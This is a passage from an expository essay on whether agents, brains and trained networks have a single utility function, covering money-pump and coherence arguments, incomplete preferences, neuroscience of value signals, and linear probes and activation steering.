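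A robot that gave Alice's utility a fixed weight *r* and Bob's a weight of 1 − *r* could not carry out this policy. Once it had seen the cake, it would assign a score of 30*r* to giving Alice all of it, 20 to splitting it and 30(1 − *r*) to giving Bob all of it. If *r* is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake. If *r* is outside that range, the same person gets everything whatever the colour. If *r* is exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie, and either Alice or Bob expects at most 20 however the robot breaks the tie.

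Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the robot always chooses the action that maximises

*w*₁ P₁(*o*) E₁ + *w*₂ P₂(*o*) E₂.

Here *o* is everything the robot has observed so far, P₁(*o*) is the probability Alice originally assigned to those observations (taking the robot's actions as given), and E₁ is her expected utility from the action, according to her updated beliefs. P₂(*o*) and E₂ are the corresponding quantities for Bob. The weights shift towards whoever predicted the observations better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3.

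If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁(*o*) and P₂(*o*) are always equal, the relative weights never change, and Harsanyi's formula applies. The result for differing beliefs assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

A utility function fitted only to what the robot did with a red cake might give weight to Alice's interests and none to Bob's, and it would be wrong about the next green cake. Critch and Russell show that the robot acts as if a coin toss at the start, with the starting weights as its odds, had decided whether the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, or works as Bob believes and only his counts. The robot maximises expected utility across these two possibilities, which ranks whole policies rather than ways of dividing a cake.

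It is unclear whether this applies to the values inside a single agent. In Turner's planning code, one world model makes all the predictions. If several shards used the same model, their beliefs would not differ and fixed weights would be enough. Circuits that formed in different situations might have their own expectations, but they would still need their own utilities. It is also not obvious why training would produce the right shifts in weight, because reinforcement strengthens circuits that preceded reward, whether or not they predicted what the agent would observe.

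## Whether avoiding sure losses leads to a single utility function

So far, nothing has forced the candy agent to choose between its two rankings, one for hunger and one for satiety, and an observer can combine them in several ways. The coherence argument is meant to give the agent a reason to choose. According to this argument, if an agent's choices do not fit expected utility maximisation, someone could lead it step by step into a loss it could have avoided. Capable agents will tend not to waste what they care about, so they should come to look like maximisers.

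### Money pumps

The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. They then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, so they end up with the slice they started with and one penny less.

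A series of trades like this is called a money pump. The person has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy was better in some way they care about and worse in none. Here, they could have kept the first slice and the penny.

The same reasoning applies to rates of exchange. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. Yudkowsky concludes that if Alice's trades avoid this kind of loss, they will be consistent with some set of relative values for the fruits.

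These values are only an as-if utility, meaning that the agent chooses as if it were maximising them. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who funds everything that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and nothing that costs more than $600,000. If there are no options in between, his decisions fit any price on a life in that range, though he may never have thought of one.

Whether Alice has lost anything also depends on what she wants. A reader commenting on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* pointed out that the fruit might be a burden. If an apple is worth −2 to her and an orange −7, her holdings are worth −23, −21, −18 and −17 in turn, so every trade leaves her better off.

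Yudkowsky builds another money pump for people with Allais's preferences, which violate the independence axiom. A switch starts at A, which pays $1 million for certain, and can be moved to B, which pays $5 million with a probability of 90%. A coin flip decides whether the switch pays out. Before the flip, many people would pay a penny to move the switch to B, because they prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the flip allows a payout, they would pay another penny to move the switch back to A and get the certain million. They end up one or two pennies poorer than if they had left the switch at A, depending on how the coin lands.

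Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote to his essay that these are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not theorems themselves. *Coherence theorems*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, sketches the hoped-for result that an agent whose behaviour fits no "consistent global preference ordering" must be executing dominated strategies. The candy agent has two consistent orderings, but neither is global.

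### The candy agent and the dealer

Suppose the candy agent holds the book, and a dealer visits whenever its appetite changes. The agent pays 1 to swap the book for candy when it is hungry, and pays 1 to swap back when it is sated. After *n* rounds it has paid 2*n* and holds the book again.

If the agent cares only about what it holds at the end, it has lost 2*n*. But suppose it eats a few pieces from the bag each time it is hungry and reads a chapter each time it is full. Then it has bought *n* snacks and *n* chapters at prices it was willing to pay, as a commuter pays for a bus to work and another home. The record of trades is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the agent has lost anything.

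Even an agent that cares only about the final item can escape this pump without merging its rankings. Suppose it knows that the dealer's last visit will come when it is sated. When hungry, it can foresee that it will later buy the book back, so paying for candy would achieve nothing. It keeps the book and its money, although it would still rather end up with candy.

The apple makes a more troubling pump possible. The agent starts with candy. When sated, it swaps the candy for the book, and when hungry, it swaps the book for the apple. It has paid no fees, but it prefers candy to the apple in both states. If the final item is what matters, the agent is worse off by both rankings, and we can conclude this without comparing hunger with satiety.

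### Utilities over whole histories

Rohin Shah objects that the coherence argument leaves us free to choose what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories, any behaviour fits some utility function, just as any policy fits some reward function. Even a robot that twitches at random maximises a utility function that ranks exactly those twitches highest, so "this AI will look like a utility maximiser" does not predict what the AI will do.

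Shah also observes that in a world without chance, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes. It would be strange if transitivity alone made an AI dangerous. He thinks people will probably build AI systems that pursue goals, but that the reasons to expect this are facts about people and training, not the theorem.

An obvious response is to count only momentary states of the world as outcomes. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, considers an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The agent has wasted $150 if only states matter, but it may have wanted the round trip if histories matter.

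Ngo knows of no coherence theorem that favours states over histories, and many ordinary goals concern histories. An author may want at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years, but no single moment contains enough information to show whether this has happened. Restricting outcomes to states would not make the argument sound either. The traveller comes home slightly older, perhaps sunburnt, and with new memories, so it never returns to exactly the same state. An observer has to decide which differences to ignore before saying that it went in a circle, and the theorems do not determine which.

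Ngo has since lost confidence in his exact definitions of an agent's coherence over time, though not in the general point. Researchers still don't agree on what it would mean for a real agent, acting over time, to be a coherent maximiser.

Ronny Fernandez replied to Shah that the length of a description matters. The twitching robot's utility function is as long as a list of its twitches, whereas "win at chess" is much shorter than a list of a chess program's moves. On this view, an agent is goal-directed to the extent that treating it as a maximiser is an efficient way to predict it. Shah had already considered a similar definition and argued against it. Like Orseau's approach, Fernandez's proposal depends on which descriptions count as short.

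Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that Shah looks only at behaviour. She compares two parked cars. The couple in one is enjoying a chat, while the couple in the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, two agents may behave identically for now even though only one has an internal conflict that gives it a reason to change.

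Her example of such an agent is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for agreeing to go only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for access that is no better than what it had for $5. If the assistant wants good memberships and money, and has weighed them differently in each decision, it has a reason to weigh them consistently, though an observer could instead say that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

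Grace expects such repairs to keep an agent's preferences roughly as they were but make them less wasteful. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing elaborate sequences of trades. An agent that stops working against itself gets more of what it wants, which is why Grace thinks coherence arguments point to a force towards goal-directed behaviour. She does not say how strong the force is, and she notes that humans have kept their Allais preferences.

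She allows an exception that fits the candy agent well. An agent that really does value red balls more on Tuesdays is not inconsistent and is under no internal pressure to change. Likewise, if the candy agent values having candy while hungry and reading while full, paying the dealer in both states is not a mistake. But if it values the final item and hunger merely sways its judgement, it is under pressure to change.

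Some agents may face no such pressure. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* limits the arguments to creatures with preferences that their own choices might frustrate. The agent made of eight reflexes may have no such preferences. If so, the dealer can take its money without frustrating anything it wants.

Defenders of the coherence argument also argue that training which grades an agent by later results will weed out strategies that go round in circles, along with any preference for circular histories. Steven Byrnes accepts this but regards it as a separate step. One must first show that the agent cares about outcomes before concluding that a highly competent agent will pursue them efficiently. Byrnes thinks there are good arguments for the first step and expects powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but he objects that Yudkowsky's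 writings tend to assume that step.

### Gaps in a ranking

Even if the agent cares about outcomes, it may not rank all of them. When the candy agent orders something for next week, its two rankings agree only that candy is better than the apple, so it doesn't rank candy against the book. The philosopher Elliott Thornley calls this kind of missing comparison a preferential gap.

A gap differs from indifference. If the agent were indifferent between candy and the book, adding a dollar to either would make it prefer that option, but with a gap it may still have no preference. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where adding a dollar to the egg would probably not help anyone decide. An agent with such gaps violates completeness, so it cannot be an expected utility maximiser.

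Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows that agents are liable to follow dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about trades or losses. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky thinks is the real basis for the argument that avoiding sure losses requires maximising utility, concerns dominated strategies but assumes complete and transitive preferences.

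Shah answered with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a fixed price for switching between any two worlds and never makes a net payment over a round trip. If it would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it must demand payment to go from 3 back to 1. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but it rules out only cycles, which is much weaker than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The theorem also doesn't apply to the candy agent's swaps, because the agent's price for exchanging the book for candy changes with its appetite. If appetite is part of the world, each price is fixed, but the agent then moves between hungry and sated worlds without buying anything.

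No money pump is known for violations of the continuity axiom either. Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, explains that an agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid any chance of a terrible outcome, however small, which may be unwise but is not a sure loss.

Two short sequences of offers show what an agent with gaps in its preferences needs to do to avoid a sure loss. In both, the agent knows all the offers in advance and cares only about which item it ends up with.

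- Downward offers: the agent holds candy and may swap it for the book. If it does, it may then swap the book for the apple.
- Upward offers: the agent holds the apple and may swap it for the book. If it does, it may then swap the book for candy.

Suppose an agent prefers candy to an apple but doesn't rank a book against either. If it sometimes accepts swaps between unranked items, it could trade the candy for the book and then the book for the apple. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth proposes that an agent should swap only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. Under this rule, an agent that starts with the candy won't trade it for the book or the apple. But an agent that starts with the apple also refuses the book, so it keeps the apple even when it could have traded the book for candy.

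Thornley's rule is that an agent should never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. If the agent gives up candy for the book, it must then refuse the apple. The rule depends only on past rejections, so by itself it doesn't stop the agent from keeping the apple in the upward sequence. To avoid that, the agent must also foresee that keeping the apple means giving up the candy.

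Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) builds foresight into the agent's choice rule by comparing whole plans. At each point, the agent discards every plan that it ranks below another available plan, and then any plan that it ranks exactly equal to a discarded one. If some of the remaining plans were also acceptable at the start, it chooses among those.

In the downward sequence, the plan that ends with the apple is worse than keeping the candy, so the agent never carries it out. Once the agent holds the book, keeping it and swapping it for the apple both look acceptable, but only keeping it was acceptable at the start. In the upward sequence, the agent immediately discards the plan of keeping the apple.

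| Rule | Possible results of downward offers | Possible results of upward offers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any swap that isn't for something worse | candy, book, apple | apple, book, candy |
| Swap only for something strictly better (Wentworth) | candy | apple |
| Never choose below a rejected option (Thornley) | candy, book | apple, book, candy |
| Compare whole plans (Petersen) | candy, book | book, candy |

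Petersen proves that agents following this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, and extends the result to decisions involving chance. The agent's preferences need not be complete or even transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference. The proof therefore covers the candy agent's partial ranking but not the circular taste in pizza.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson rejects this solution. When the agent holds the book and is offered the apple, the candy is no longer available. Gustafsson thinks a rational agent should decide by what it can still get. Nothing it can still get is better than the apple, so on his view it has no reason to refuse. Thornley answers that he is predicting what advanced AI systems will do, not saying what rationality requires. A system could well remember what it has turned down, and this would protect it with little downside.

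Thornley needs only for such an agent to be possible to make that prediction, and Petersen's proofs show that it is. Gustafsson may be right about rationality, but it would not follow that a trained network must adopt his remedy, which is to have no gaps in its preferences. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness works when the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour. That depends on whether an agent that manages its gaps well behaves any differently from a maximiser.

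### Subagents that make deals

*Why Subagents?* describes an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members each have their own utility function and can veto any swap that makes them worse off. The candy agent could have a hungry member and a sated member, and would accept a swap only if at least one of them gained and neither lost. The committee has no single utility function, but no series of swaps it accepts can lead to a loss that both members recognise.

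Wentworth and David Lorell later argued against this picture in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They think the members would do better by making deals in advance, which would tend to fill the gaps. Suppose a fair coin determines which offer the agent gets. On heads, the agent will hold candy and may swap it for the book plus a dollar. On tails, the agent will hold the book and may swap it for candy plus a dollar. A dollar is too little to close the gap in either case.

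| Plan | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | candy | book |
| Accept both swaps | book and $1 | candy and $1 |
| Always end with the book | book and $1 | book |
| Always end with candy | candy | candy and $1 |

A committee whose members each have a veto refuses both swaps, because each swap would make one member worse off. But accepting both would keep the even chance of candy or the book and add a guaranteed dollar. Before the coin lands, each member should therefore be willing to give up one veto if the other does the same.

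This is a good argument against a committee that votes on one swap at a time. It is weaker against Petersen's agent, which compares plans before the coin lands and so never refuses both swaps. But each of the three plans it might choose also fits a complete ranking, with the book well above the candy, the candy well above the book, or the two ranked equally so that the dollar breaks the tie. Someone who saw only this decision could not tell Petersen's agent from a utility maximiser.

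Petersen replies that the ranking is still incomplete, because all three plans were open to the agent at the start. He compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it had no preference for hay. A critic discussing his article answered that this merely moves the completion of the ranking to the first moment, since from then on the agent acts as though it had complete preferences. The critic was thinking of Thornley's proposal to use gaps in an AI's ranking to make it indifferent to being shut down. For that purpose, what the agent actually does matters more than what it might have done.

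Unforeseen offers can permanently fill some gaps in the agent's preferences. If it has given up candy for the book and someone unexpectedly offers it the apple, it must refuse, as if it ranked the book above the apple. Petersen proves a limit on this effect for decisions without chance. Suppose the options fall into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. Then the best options of the different classes remain unranked against one another, however many choices the agent faces. For the candy agent, one class contains candy and the apple, and the other contains only the book. Its past choices may lead it to rank the apple against the book, but never force it to do the same for candy and the book.

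### Agents that can revise themselves

Suppose the candy agent can examine its own circuits and notices that the dealer could get it to swap the candy for the book, then the book for the apple. It could prevent the loss by deleting one of its two rankings and using the other in every state. It could also prevent the loss by remembering what it has turned down, planning both swaps together, or avoiding the dealer, but only deleting a ranking would leave it with a single ordering of the three items.

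An agent that deletes one of its rankings loses something by its own standards. When it is hungry, it would rather keep the hungry ranking, and when it is sated, it would rather keep the sated one. Bales makes a similar point about an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor. If the successor consistently prefers A to C, it will pay to exchange C for A, which the original agent considers a change for the worse. An inconsistent agent may therefore have reason to keep its inconsistency.

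An agent made of contextual circuits also needs more than memory to avoid a sure loss. Thornley's rule never makes an agent with a gap act against its preferences, because that agent has no preference between the book and the apple. But when the candy agent is hungry, its active circuits favour the apple. Some other influence must override them, such as a circuit that responds to the memory of the candy and to the expected final result. An agent whose circuits respond only to present hunger would take the apple.

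How much pressure there is to make any of these changes depends on the agent's surroundings. A pump does no harm unless someone, or some run of events, makes the right offers in the right order. Bales points out that company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles, yet companies survive in ruthless markets. Consistent preferences are also no defence against fraud or threats, and effort spent on consistency could go into something more useful, such as a better understanding of finance. He concludes that advanced AI systems will probably move closer to expected utility maximisation, mainly in situations they meet often or where others are likely to exploit them. (Researchers have measured whether language models become more consistent as they become more capable.)

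This is a plausible forecast for an agent made of shards. If it trades candy and books every day, it has good reason to settle on an exchange rate between them, but much less reason to settle on one for things it never has to exchange. The threat of a money pump also doesn't determine what the rate will be. Yudkowsky notes that any of the six strict rankings of three pizza toppings would avoid losing the penny, and a candy agent might adopt a different ranking if it revised itself before lunch rather than after.

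## Evidence from brains on whether choice uses a common scale of value

An agent's exchange rate between candy and books may be only a pattern in its trades, or it may come from comparing two numbers inside the agent. Turner's argument is partly about which of these is true of people. If a person's values are shards, the brain can choose without scoring its options on a shared scale. Many neuroscientists who study choice have assumed that it uses such a scale, which they call a "common currency".

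Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally chooses by computing values on a common scale. They define a value as a number for the worth of a particular item. It must be comparable across goods as different as food, water and free time, and must not depend on what else is available. A brain that computed such numbers and chose by them would have a represented utility.

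### Neurons that track the value of juice

Most of the evidence for a common scale comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Shi (2021) describes the main experiments in *Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices*. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from single neurons there while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is equally likely to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of peppermint tea, a drop of grape juice is worth three times as much to it as a drop of tea, and an experimenter can express the value of every offer in drops of tea.

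Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three groups of neurons. Offer value cells track the value of one juice, whether or not the monkey chooses it. Chosen juice cells indicate which juice the monkey chooses. Chosen value cells track the value of the chosen offer, whichever juice it contains.

| Offers | Value of grape offer | Value of tea offer | Chosen juice | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape, 2 tea | 3 | 2 | grape | 3 |
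| 1 grape, 6 tea | 3 | 6 | tea | 6 |
| 2 grape, 3 tea | 6 | 3 | grape | 6 |

A chosen value cell responds similarly to six drops of tea and two drops of grape, as expected if the brain uses a common scale. But its activity depends on which juice the monkey chooses, so the choice probably isn't based on it. Padoa-Schioppa proposes that the brain instead compares the activity of offer value cells, each of which tracks the value of a single juice.

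An offer value cell fires faster as its juice becomes more valuable, but the slope is shallower when the session includes a wider range of values. The same firing rate can therefore represent different values in different sessions. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that changing the range does not change monkeys' preferences, so the brain must correct for the change in slope before the monkey chooses.

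Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a neuron's response to one option depends on the other options available. In one, monkeys chose between three juices offered in pairs, and the neurons for juice B responded the same way to it whether the alternative was A or C. In an earlier experiment, neurons responded weakly to B when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. Hayden and Niv think most later findings resemble the earlier result, which would mean that the neurons reflect a preference among the available options rather than the value of each.

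Appetite also affects how neurons respond to signs of reward. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) cites recordings in which orbitofrontal neurons responded to a smell that predicted a certain juice, and responded less once the animal had drunk its fill. But if firing rates rescale to fit the recent offers, equal rates in two contexts do not imply equal values. In that case, checking whether the candy agent's neurons fire faster for candy-while-hungry or for the book-while-sated would not settle its missing comparisons.

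Brain imaging extends the evidence to people and to more kinds of goods. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), activity in overlapping regions at the front of the brain rises with the subjective value of money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. In one experiment, activity in part of this area tracked the rate at which people traded money for the sight of attractive faces. *Independent and interacting value systems for reward and information* (2022) found separate signals in the prefrontal cortex for the value of a reward and the value of learning something. These signals combined in the striatum, a deeper structure involved in selecting actions, where activity tracked how likely the person was to choose an option.

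### Changing choices with an electric current

None of these recordings shows that the neurons affect the choice. Shi, Sébastien Ballesta and two colleagues tested whether they do by passing electric current through the orbitofrontal cortex of three rhesus monkeys. The neurons for different juices are mixed together there, so no electrode can stimulate only the neurons for grape juice. The researchers instead made use of how the neurons adapt to the range of offers.

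Suppose in one session the grape offers are worth between 0 and 6 drops of tea, and the tea offers between 0 and 10. Both groups of cells fire 10 spikes per second faster at the top of their range than at the bottom. A current that adds one spike per second to every cell's firing rate is then like raising the value of the grape offer by 0.6 drops of tea and that of the tea offer by 1 drop. The monkey's choices should shift towards tea, the juice with the wider range.

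Two monkeys chose between juices about 500 times in each of 96 sessions. On roughly half the trials, the researchers applied a current of 50 microamps through an electrode during the one second when both offers were on the screen. As predicted, choices tended to shift towards the juice with the wider range. The correlation between the shift and the difference in ranges was 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so the difference accounted for about 28% and 8% of the variation between sessions. In 33 pairs of sessions, the researchers kept the same electrode position and juices and changed only the amounts on offer. The shift still tended to follow the difference in ranges.

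When the juices appeared one after the other, currents of 100 microamps or more moved choices away from whichever juice was on the screen during stimulation, as if the current had interfered with valuing it. Stimulation during the second offer, when the monkey could first compare the two juices, also made its choices more variable.

This is the best evidence that a brain contains a represented utility, because altering the supposed utility changed choices in a way that a theory of value had predicted. If the current had merely confused the monkeys, or made them fall back on their favourite juice, that would not explain why the shift in their choices depended on the range. Shi goes further and describes the results as validating the centuries-old hypothesis that economic choices rely on computing and comparing subjective values, but they do so only for trained monkeys choosing between two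 juices. Nobody has shown that monkeys would use the same cells to weigh juice against safety or company.

Experiments that switch off the orbitofrontal cortex have given less consistent results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced the middle part of this region in rats, having silenced the outer part in earlier work. Neither intervention changed how the rats chose between goods, although silencing the middle part did disrupt their behaviour in a different task, so the method was working. By contrast, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that silencing the outer part in mice changed the relative values of the juices erratically and made choices more variable. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads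 economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and part of the striatum for a task of this kind.

Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, offer an explanation for the negative results. They think the orbitofrontal cortex represents the structure of a task, such as what leads to what, and that an animal does not need this region when it has directly experienced how good each option is. If so, the region would help to predict value in unfamiliar situations but would not be where every choice is made.

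### What a correlate of value leaves open

Experimenters infer a juice's value from the animal's choices, so anything that influences those choices will correlate with value. Hayden and Niv list attention, arousal, surprise and the vigour of the coming movement as alternative explanations for neural activity that correlates with value. The neurons might also represent which picture is on the screen. With only a few pictures, some neurons will by chance respond most to the picture for the best juice and least to the one for the worst. This would explain why some orbitofrontal neurons fire faster as value rises, others fire more slowly, and most show no relation to value.

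Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, in which an animal sees two pictures together, each promising 0.1 millilitres of juice, and its neurons' response is compared with their response to a single picture promising 0.2. If the animal has never seen the pair before, it cannot have learned to treat the pair as a single item, so a matching response would suggest that the neurons had added two values. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had done this. In the closest one that Shi describes, monkeys were offered bundles of two different juices, and some neurons tracked the value of the whole bundle. Using different juices is an improvement, because neurons that pass Hayden and Niv's version might be adding volumes rather than values. However, monkeys can learn to treat a familiar bundle as a single item.

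Hayden and Niv also raise what they call the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". Drawing attention to an item can make people prefer it, which presumably does not make it worth more. To distinguish neurons that encode value from neurons that encode preference, experimenters would need a case where the two differ, but they have no measure of value apart from preference. This is a serious problem for attempts to find an item's true worth in the brain. It matters less for attempts to find represented utility, because even a quantity that rises whenever attention does could qualify.

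They also argue that people can choose without any such quantity. Someone choosing a flat could combine price, size and location into one score for each flat, or pick the flat that is best on the most of these. In laboratory studies, people who must uncover information piece by piece tend to compare all the options on one attribute before moving to the next, which would be an odd way to calculate a total for each option.

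One such rule, the priority heuristic, produces the Allais preferences, which no expected utility function can fit. The chooser compares the worst outcomes first, then the chances of those outcomes, then the best outcomes, and stops at the first clear difference. In the ticket example, the safe option pays at least $2,400 and the risky one may pay nothing, so the chooser takes the safe one. After the prize on tickets 35 to 100 is cut to zero, both options may pay nothing, and their chances of doing so are nearly the same, at 66% and 67%. The chooser therefore compares the best prizes and takes the risky option for its $2,500.

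### Learning actions without learning values

Hayden and Niv favour direct policy learning instead, which Niv has also defended with Daniel Bennett and Angela Langdon. In an actor-critic version, the critic scores only the overall situation, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat an action when the result is better than the critic predicted.

Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A value learner's estimates end up close to those numbers. The actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 if it happens to settle on the third action. This policy is optimal, but it does not record that the fourth action is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

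In a brain that has a critic as well as a policy, a value signal could belong to the critic and play no part in the choice. The activity of dopamine neurons resembles the difference between received and expected reward, but this does not show whether the brain chooses by comparing values, since that difference could be used to train either a set of values or a policy.

The two kinds of learner need different signals when an animal sees the reward it would have got from the option it rejected. Suppose the animal chooses A over B, each option gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the animal then sees both rewards.

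| Result of A | Result of B | Value learner | Policy learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | raises A, lowers B | shifts towards A |
| 1 | 1 | raises both | no change |
| 0 | 0 | lowers both | no change |
| 0 | 1 | lowers A, raises B | shifts towards B |

The value learner needs a separate error for each option, while the policy learner can learn from one signal that rises with A's result and falls with B's. Their choices can also differ. Suppose a value learner rates A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, and moves each estimate a fifth of the way towards the latest result. If each option then pays out 1, the estimates become 0.84 and 0.36. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.48, so the value learner becomes less sure of A, but the policy learner does not.

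Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw ran an experiment of this kind with people in 2011. According to Hayden and Niv, both the choices and the error signals in the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, suggested that people were adjusting the two options in opposite directions, as a policy learner would. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (2017) complicates this interpretation. Activity in the striatum again rose with the difference between the two results, but it also fell as the difference the person expected grew. A learner would subtract an expectation to learn the size of a difference, so these people may have learned how much better one option was than the other, which is a kind of value, though only within the pair.

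Other experiments give mixed evidence. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) compared two models of how nine mice learned to collect a reward after a cue. The policy-learning model fit better than a value-learning model with the same number of adjustable parameters, but the mice did not have to choose between goods. In *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* (2024), a model that learns the values of actions captured the main features of the dopamine signals, most closely in a region associated with habits. An actor-critic needs the values of situations but not those of actions. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain* (2017) reports signals for both in people, though some of the evidence for action values fell short of the usual statistical threshold among those who learned the task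 well.

A 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues bears more directly on whether choice uses a common scale. People learned which of two options was more likely to win money, and which of two others was less likely to lose it. Say the options in the first pair won 1 with chances of 75% and 25%, and those in the second lost 1 with chances of 25% and 75%. When the experimenters then paired the worse winning option, worth 0.25 on average, with the better losing option, worth −0.25, people tended to choose the losing option.

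Hayden and Niv think only policy learning explains this mistake, because the better loser was the right choice in its original pair. But a value learner that measured each result against the average for its pair would make the same mistake. The winning pair averages 0.5 and the losing pair −0.5, so the worse winner would score −0.25 and the better loser 0.25. On either explanation, these people resemble the candy agent, because they had learned a sensible ranking in each context but had no reliable scale for comparing options across contexts.

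### How an agent divides up its options

A brain that computes values still has to divide a choice into options to value. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argued in 2024 that some of a person's values lie in how they make this division. Her example is Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. Masha no longer sees any point in separating meat from dairy, and her feelings agree with her new beliefs. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she may end up with a different meal than if she had asked "spicy or not?"

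In reinforcement learning, an agent can learn values only for the situations and actions it distinguishes. Suppose candy gives the candy agent a reward of 1, the book 0.6 and the apple 0. If the agent chooses between eating and reading, and has eaten candy and apples equally often, eating has an average reward of 0.5, so it reads. If it instead chooses between something from the sweet jar and something else, it takes the candy. The rewards are the same in both cases, so they do not by themselves determine what the agent will pursue.

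Aronowitz argues that the way people divide their options comes partly from old habits, the layout of buildings, errors, and values they have since given up. An ideal agent could instead work out the most useful division from its explicit values and its beliefs about the world. She concludes that people's divisions are part of what it is for them to value something.

The example shows that a division can affect choices, but it is less clear that Masha still values keeping meat and dairy apart, since she might be glad to drop the question if someone pointed it out. Turner's use of "value" makes her case easier to accept, because it covers learned influences on decisions, including a leftover habit that affects what she eats for lunch, whether or not she endorses it. Either way, a list of the values her brain computes would leave out something that affects what she does.

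### What plays the role of reward in people

If people learn as these models suggest, something in them must serve as reward. De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that two requirements on reward are in tension. Reward has to be simple enough for an inborn signal to provide, yet it is also supposed to be what the person is ultimately trying to get.

One proposal is that reward consists of inborn signals, such as those for sugar, sex or injury. Science and love would then be only means to more of the positive signals, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them. Another proposal is that reward consists of achieving goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish. But people acquire such goals, presumably by learning, and learning already requires an objective.

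De Font-Reaulx suggests that inborn signals are evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", which the mind estimates and tries to maximise. He compares them to the light that reaches the eye, which is evidence of an object's distance but is not the distance itself. Pressing the button would create misleading evidence, as an optical illusion does. Someone who wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories has revised their estimate of its value without tasting anything.

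This is close to Hebbar's idea that an agent's evaluations only approximate its utility function, which Turner rejected as an account of people. De Font-Reaulx does not think basic value has to correspond to anything in the world. He imagines a man called Kurt who optimises for holiness, and whose behaviour makes sense even if nothing is holy. The estimates can also be permanently wrong. Ordinary reward learning finds the right values if the signals are correct on average, but not if they are systematically misleading, for example if healthy eating is what matters but the signal responds to sugar.

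Basic value exists in this sense only if the brain contains a single scale that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. The stimulation experiments support something like this for two juices in one session. The people who preferred a losing option to a winning one are harder to explain, unless their estimates of basic value were badly wrong even though they had seen the wins and losses themselves.

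## Experiments on value representations inside trained networks

Researchers looking for a scale of value in an artificial network can read every activation (each unit's output as the network processes an input), change any of them, and run the network again. To look for one in a brain, they have to work with electrodes and scanners.

Much of this work relies on linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict something, such as whether a text mentions candy. If two units have activations of 2 and 1, and the probe's weights are 3 and −1, the probe's score is 5. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations. Activation steering means adding a multiple of such a direction to the activations while the network runs. Adding a tenth of (3, −1) changes the two activations to 2.3 and 0.9, which raises the score to 6.

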